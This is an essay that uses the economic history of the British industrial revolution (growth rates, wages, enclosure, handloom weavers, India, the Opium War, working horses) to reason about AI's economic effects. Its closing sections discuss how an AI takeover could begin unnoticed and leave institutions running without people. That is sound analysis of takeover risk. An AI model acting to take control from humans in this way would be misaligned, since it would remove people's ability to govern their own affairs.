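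Shalizi describes these systems more carefully than Stross does. He uses "drive" reluctantly, because "agenda" or "purpose" would make them sound too human, and he denies that they are intelligent as we experience intelligence. This makes his claim easier to defend, but it also makes markets and bureaucracies less like the goal-directed AI that people fear. He calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished theory. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who took up the idea, sees two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the pattern that the rest of the world is likely to follow.

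The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure how unusual the change was in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). He fitted curves to estimates, mostly DeLong's, of world output over two million years and found three long periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 909 years when they lived by farming, and it now doubles about every 15 years under industry.

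Farming thus grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggests that machines able to do most mental work as well as people could cause another such jump, after which output would double in between a week and a month. Dividing industry's 15-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. His shorter range probably comes from the 1998 paper, where he estimated that industry would double output about every six years once the change from farming was complete.

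Hanson's work is better evidence that growth can speed up enormously than of when it might happen again or by how much, because two earlier jumps in growth are a very small sample and the oldest figures are partly guesswork. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has lagged well behind the long-term acceleration. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal argument.

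His model also estimates how each new economy affected the old one. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and mostly replaced it, and the change was abrupt. Industry and farming mostly helped each other, so the change was gradual. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories improved farm tools. An AI economy that competed with people for land and electricity but had no use for their work might affect people more the way farming affected hunters.

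### Slow growth and few votes

The industrial revolution was slower than its name suggests. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) estimates that output per British worker grew by a little under 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam raised productivity most in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, almost a hundred years after James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769.

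People had time to see what was happening, and many objected. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform of Parliament, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force (the Peterloo Massacre). In 1830 farm labourers began smashing the threshing machines that had taken away their winter earnings. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported hundreds to Australia.

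Speed is therefore a poor explanation for why these people couldn't change the course of events. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, and that the government stopped workers from bargaining together. Magistrates and members of Parliament deliberately chose whose interests to protect, even though markets themselves may have no purpose.

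### Two readings of enclosure

Many English villagers once farmed strips of land in open fields and could graze a cow or gather fuel on the common. Enclosure turned these fields and commons into private farms. Parliament, which landowners dominated, passed thousands of enclosure acts, mostly between about 1760 and 1830.

People who argue about AI draw opposite lessons from enclosure. On one reading, the elite deliberately impoverished most of the country to enrich itself. The economy did well, but villagers who had lived partly off the land became landless labourers, and most of them stayed poor for life. A small elite with AI could likewise take whatever was profitable to take. On the other reading, enclosure helped farmers grow more food, and England went on to achieve the first large and lasting rise in living standards in history, which eventually reached every class. Almost any reform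 would look bad in an account that mentioned only the people it hurt.

Pessimists can fairly answer that the "we" who won't be fine are people alive today. A villager harmed by industrialisation gained nothing from the prosperity of his great-grandchildren. Counting winners is also less reassuring if they needn't be human, because winners would vastly outnumber losers even if a trillion AI systems and a handful of people gained while everyone else lost.

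Enclosure did less harm to employment than the pessimistic reading suggests. Allen (2009) says in *Engels' pause* that parliamentary enclosure did not drive workers from the land, and that the poor law, a system of local relief, paid men to stay in the countryside. Villagers who lost their commons could still have work, though on other people's farms.

### Wages between 1780 and 1840

By Allen's figures, British workers gained little from industrialisation at first. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

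Crafts disputes the size of the gap. He corrects the 46 per cent to 39, and notes that Allen's cost-of-living index implies a wage increase of 18 per cent rather than 12. Two other estimates of the wage increase are much higher, at 35 per cent (Humphries and Weisdorf) and 46.5 per cent (Clark). Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates. Only Clark's estimate would mean that wages kept up with output.

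They disagree more sharply about how much of the national income went to workers:

| Workers' share of national income | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

The starting points match because Crafts took his from Allen. The later figures differ mainly because Crafts adjusts wages for the price of everything Britain produced instead of the price of what workers bought. Suppose a mill pays a steady wage while cloth halves in price and bread stays the same. The mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay each worker, but a worker who spends most of his wage on bread is hardly better off. Workers could therefore keep their share of national income while their living standards rose slowly. On Crafts's account, the new profits came largely at the expense of landowners.

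Averages also leave out what happened to particular trades. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, and that machines had cut this to 300 hours by about 1795. Weaving all the cheap yarn took more workers, so many former spinners took up handloom weaving, which was easy to learn and paid well. Crafts reports that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread. By 1830 the weavers' pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 of them were left.

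The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) says he changed his mind because he saw weavers' wages collapse, though Acemoglu and Johnson say only that this probably influenced him. In an 1821 letter, Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

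### Death rates in the towns

Higher wages were worth less to workers who had to move to a deadly town to earn them. The historians Szreter and Mooney estimated that life expectancy in large British towns averaged 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Deaths in early childhood pulled this average down, and many adults lived much longer. Szreter and Mooney blamed fast growth and local politicians who wouldn't spend money on sanitation and housing.

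Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, points out that Szreter and Mooney's figure for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and their figure for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester. She agrees that more young children died in these decades, but finds that more also died in the countryside and abroad, and suggests that scarlet fever had become more virulent. London in the early eighteenth century, before the factories, may have had a life expectancy of about 20 years. Szreter and Mooney contested her conclusions, and she defended them in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*.

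Life expectancy in England and Wales hardly improved between 1820 and the 1870s, even though the country was becoming much richer. The evidence doesn't show, however, that factories caused a general collapse in health.

### Why the gains reached workers

British workers' lives improved as employers came to need more labour and as workers gained political rights. The dates help to separate the two:

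| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1824 | Repealed the laws against trade unions, though it restricted them again the next year |
| 1832 | Gave the vote to many middle-class men |
| 1833 | Barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and created factory inspectors |
| 1847 | Limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day |
| 1867 | Gave the vote to many working men in towns |
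| 1871 | Gave trade unions secure legal status |
| 1884 | Extended the vote to many working men in the countryside |
| 1918 | Gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30 |

Allen finds that real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, then grew by 0.86 per cent a year until 1860. Wages therefore began to rise before most workers could vote or join a union that the law fully recognised, which suggests that demand for labour started the rise. After 1860 wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year, faster than output per worker. Votes and unions may have contributed to this faster growth, and cheap American grain also helped.

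Allen explains the delay in wage growth without appealing to politics. New machines made investment very profitable, but Britain had too little capital to equip its fast-growing workforce. Owners reinvested part of their profits, and by about 1850 the country had enough mills, houses and railways for wages to rise along with output. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the delay almost disappeared.

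Acemoglu and Johnson think workers gain from new technology only if it creates new tasks for people, as the railways did, and workers have enough power to claim a share of what they produce. That power clearly mattered for hours, safety and child labour, since a mill could pay higher wages and still employ eight-year-olds until this became illegal.

The demand for labour would probably not recover in the same way if AI could do the work. Displaced spinners could become weavers because no machine could yet weave cheaply, but an AI system that replaced people at one task might soon learn the task they moved to. Allen's mechanism could also fail. Victorian mill owners reinvested their profits in machines that needed people to run them, so investment eventually made workers scarce. A company that buys chips to run more AI workers adds to the supply of labour, and can do so much faster than a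 population grows.

Hanson expects that if machines could do every task, wages would fall too low for most people to live on. He isn't very worried, because the wealth of those who own land and businesses would grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of it could keep everyone comfortable. But the weavers' main asset was their skill, and other people's growing fortunes did little for them. Knowable Magazine reports that Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to intervene and retrain workers. Retraining helps only while people can still do some things better or more cheaply than machines.

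Workers' political power also depended partly on being needed. The Factory Act of 1833 gives more reason for hope, because it protected children in the mills who had no vote and little bargaining power. Hardly any of their parents could vote either, but adults campaigned for them, and some landowners in Parliament were happy to restrain the mill owners. A government can protect people who have no leverage if enough powerful people care about them or dislike those who exploit them. But AI systems would have less in common with us than Parliament had with those children, since every member had once been a child.

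Reform would also have to come much sooner. Parliament extended the vote three times in the nineteenth century, and the first two extensions were 35 years apart. The British economy grew by about 2.3 per cent a year between them, so it slightly more than doubled. If output doubled every month, as Hanson thinks possible, the same growth would take about five weeks.

### India and China

British workers at least lived in the country that was getting rich. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than 3 per cent in 1880, while Britain's share rose from about 2 per cent to 23 per cent. Many Indian spinners and weavers lost their living, although the falling share doesn't prove that India made less, because factories elsewhere greatly increased the world total.

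Indian nationalists blamed British policy for the decline of India's textile industry. Britain had long restricted imports of Indian cloth to protect its own wool and silk makers, and after it gained power over India it kept Indian duties on British cloth low. Other historians emphasise technology. Indian spinners were regarded as the best in the world, but they could not have competed for long, at any wage they could live on, with a machine that did 50,000 hours' work in 300. The economists David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue that the decline began earlier, when the breakup of the Mughal Empire hurt farming and higher grain prices raised the wages that weavers needed.

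These explanations are compatible, and none of them removes the contrast with Britain. The United States and Germany used tariffs to protect their young industries from British competition. India couldn't, because it didn't set its own tariffs. When the gains from new machines go to the countries that own them, people in other countries need a government that can bargain on their behalf.

China had its own government, and for a long time it was strong enough to refuse British demands. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor turned down a British request for more trade. By the 1830s British merchants were smuggling in large amounts of Indian opium. In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it. Britain sent a fleet that included armed steamships, which could move against wind and current and tow warships up rivers. In 1842 China had to give up Hong Kong and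 open five ports to British trade. Britain and France fought a second war from 1856 to 1860, captured Beijing and got the opium trade legalised.

In half a century, Britain went from having to accept China's refusal to being able to overrule it. That is an uncomfortable precedent for governments that expect to be able to say no to whoever controls the most advanced AI. But people chose to fight the Opium War; it wasn't the work of an impersonal system. The decision could easily have gone the other way, since in April 1840 the House of Commons rejected a motion condemning the government's China policy by only nine votes.

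### Working horses

The comparison with horses alarms people most. At first, steam engines created more work for horses, which carried goods to and from railway stations. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose to about 26 million in the late 1910s. By then cars, lorries and tractors could do the remaining jobs, and by 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left.

The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Hanson predicts much the same for human wages. Demand for labour can also fall after growing for a century, as it did for horses. In 1900, someone could have argued from long experience that new engines always create more work for horses.

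But unlike people, horses owned nothing, couldn't vote or organise, and lived and bred only as their owners decided. Some people own the machines that might replace human workers, and people can make laws about those machines. The horses' case shows what happened to workers protected only by demand for their labour. Whether people would end up in the same position depends on whether their property and political rights would survive once nobody needed their work.

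Favourable judgements of industrialisation are biased because they come from people who were born after the worst was over, mostly in countries that did well. A weaver who was 30 when his trade's wages peaked in 1805 was 65 by the time British wages began to keep pace with output. Judging the tractor's effect on horses only by those alive today would introduce a similar bias. Millions of horses went to slaughter when they stopped being useful, whereas few of today's horses pull ploughs and many belong to people who are fond of them. If an AI takeover left a few people alive and comfortable, their descendants might approve of it too.

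### Upheaval and takeover

Industrialisation ruined many people's lives without taking control away from humanity. Parliament could still regulate the mills, and later generations of workers helped to elect it. Indians lost control of their country for much longer, but they lost it to other people, who couldn't govern without Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. When enough Indians refused to cooperate, British rule became very hard to sustain. The systems Shalizi describes were made up of people at every level, so they couldn't do without people in general, however badly they treated individuals.

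A weaver in 1820 could not have known that industrialisation was only a temporary upheaval. His real wages had more than halved, Parliament had ignored his petitions, and the authorities had attacked a crowd that asked for the vote. The early stages of a permanent loss of control could look much the same. His situation was reversible, at least for his grandchildren, because the new mills, railways and armies still needed enormous numbers of people. The amount of disruption that AI causes may therefore be a poor guide to whether a takeover has begun. Even a mild change could be more dangerous than the industrial revolution if it left institutions able to run without people.
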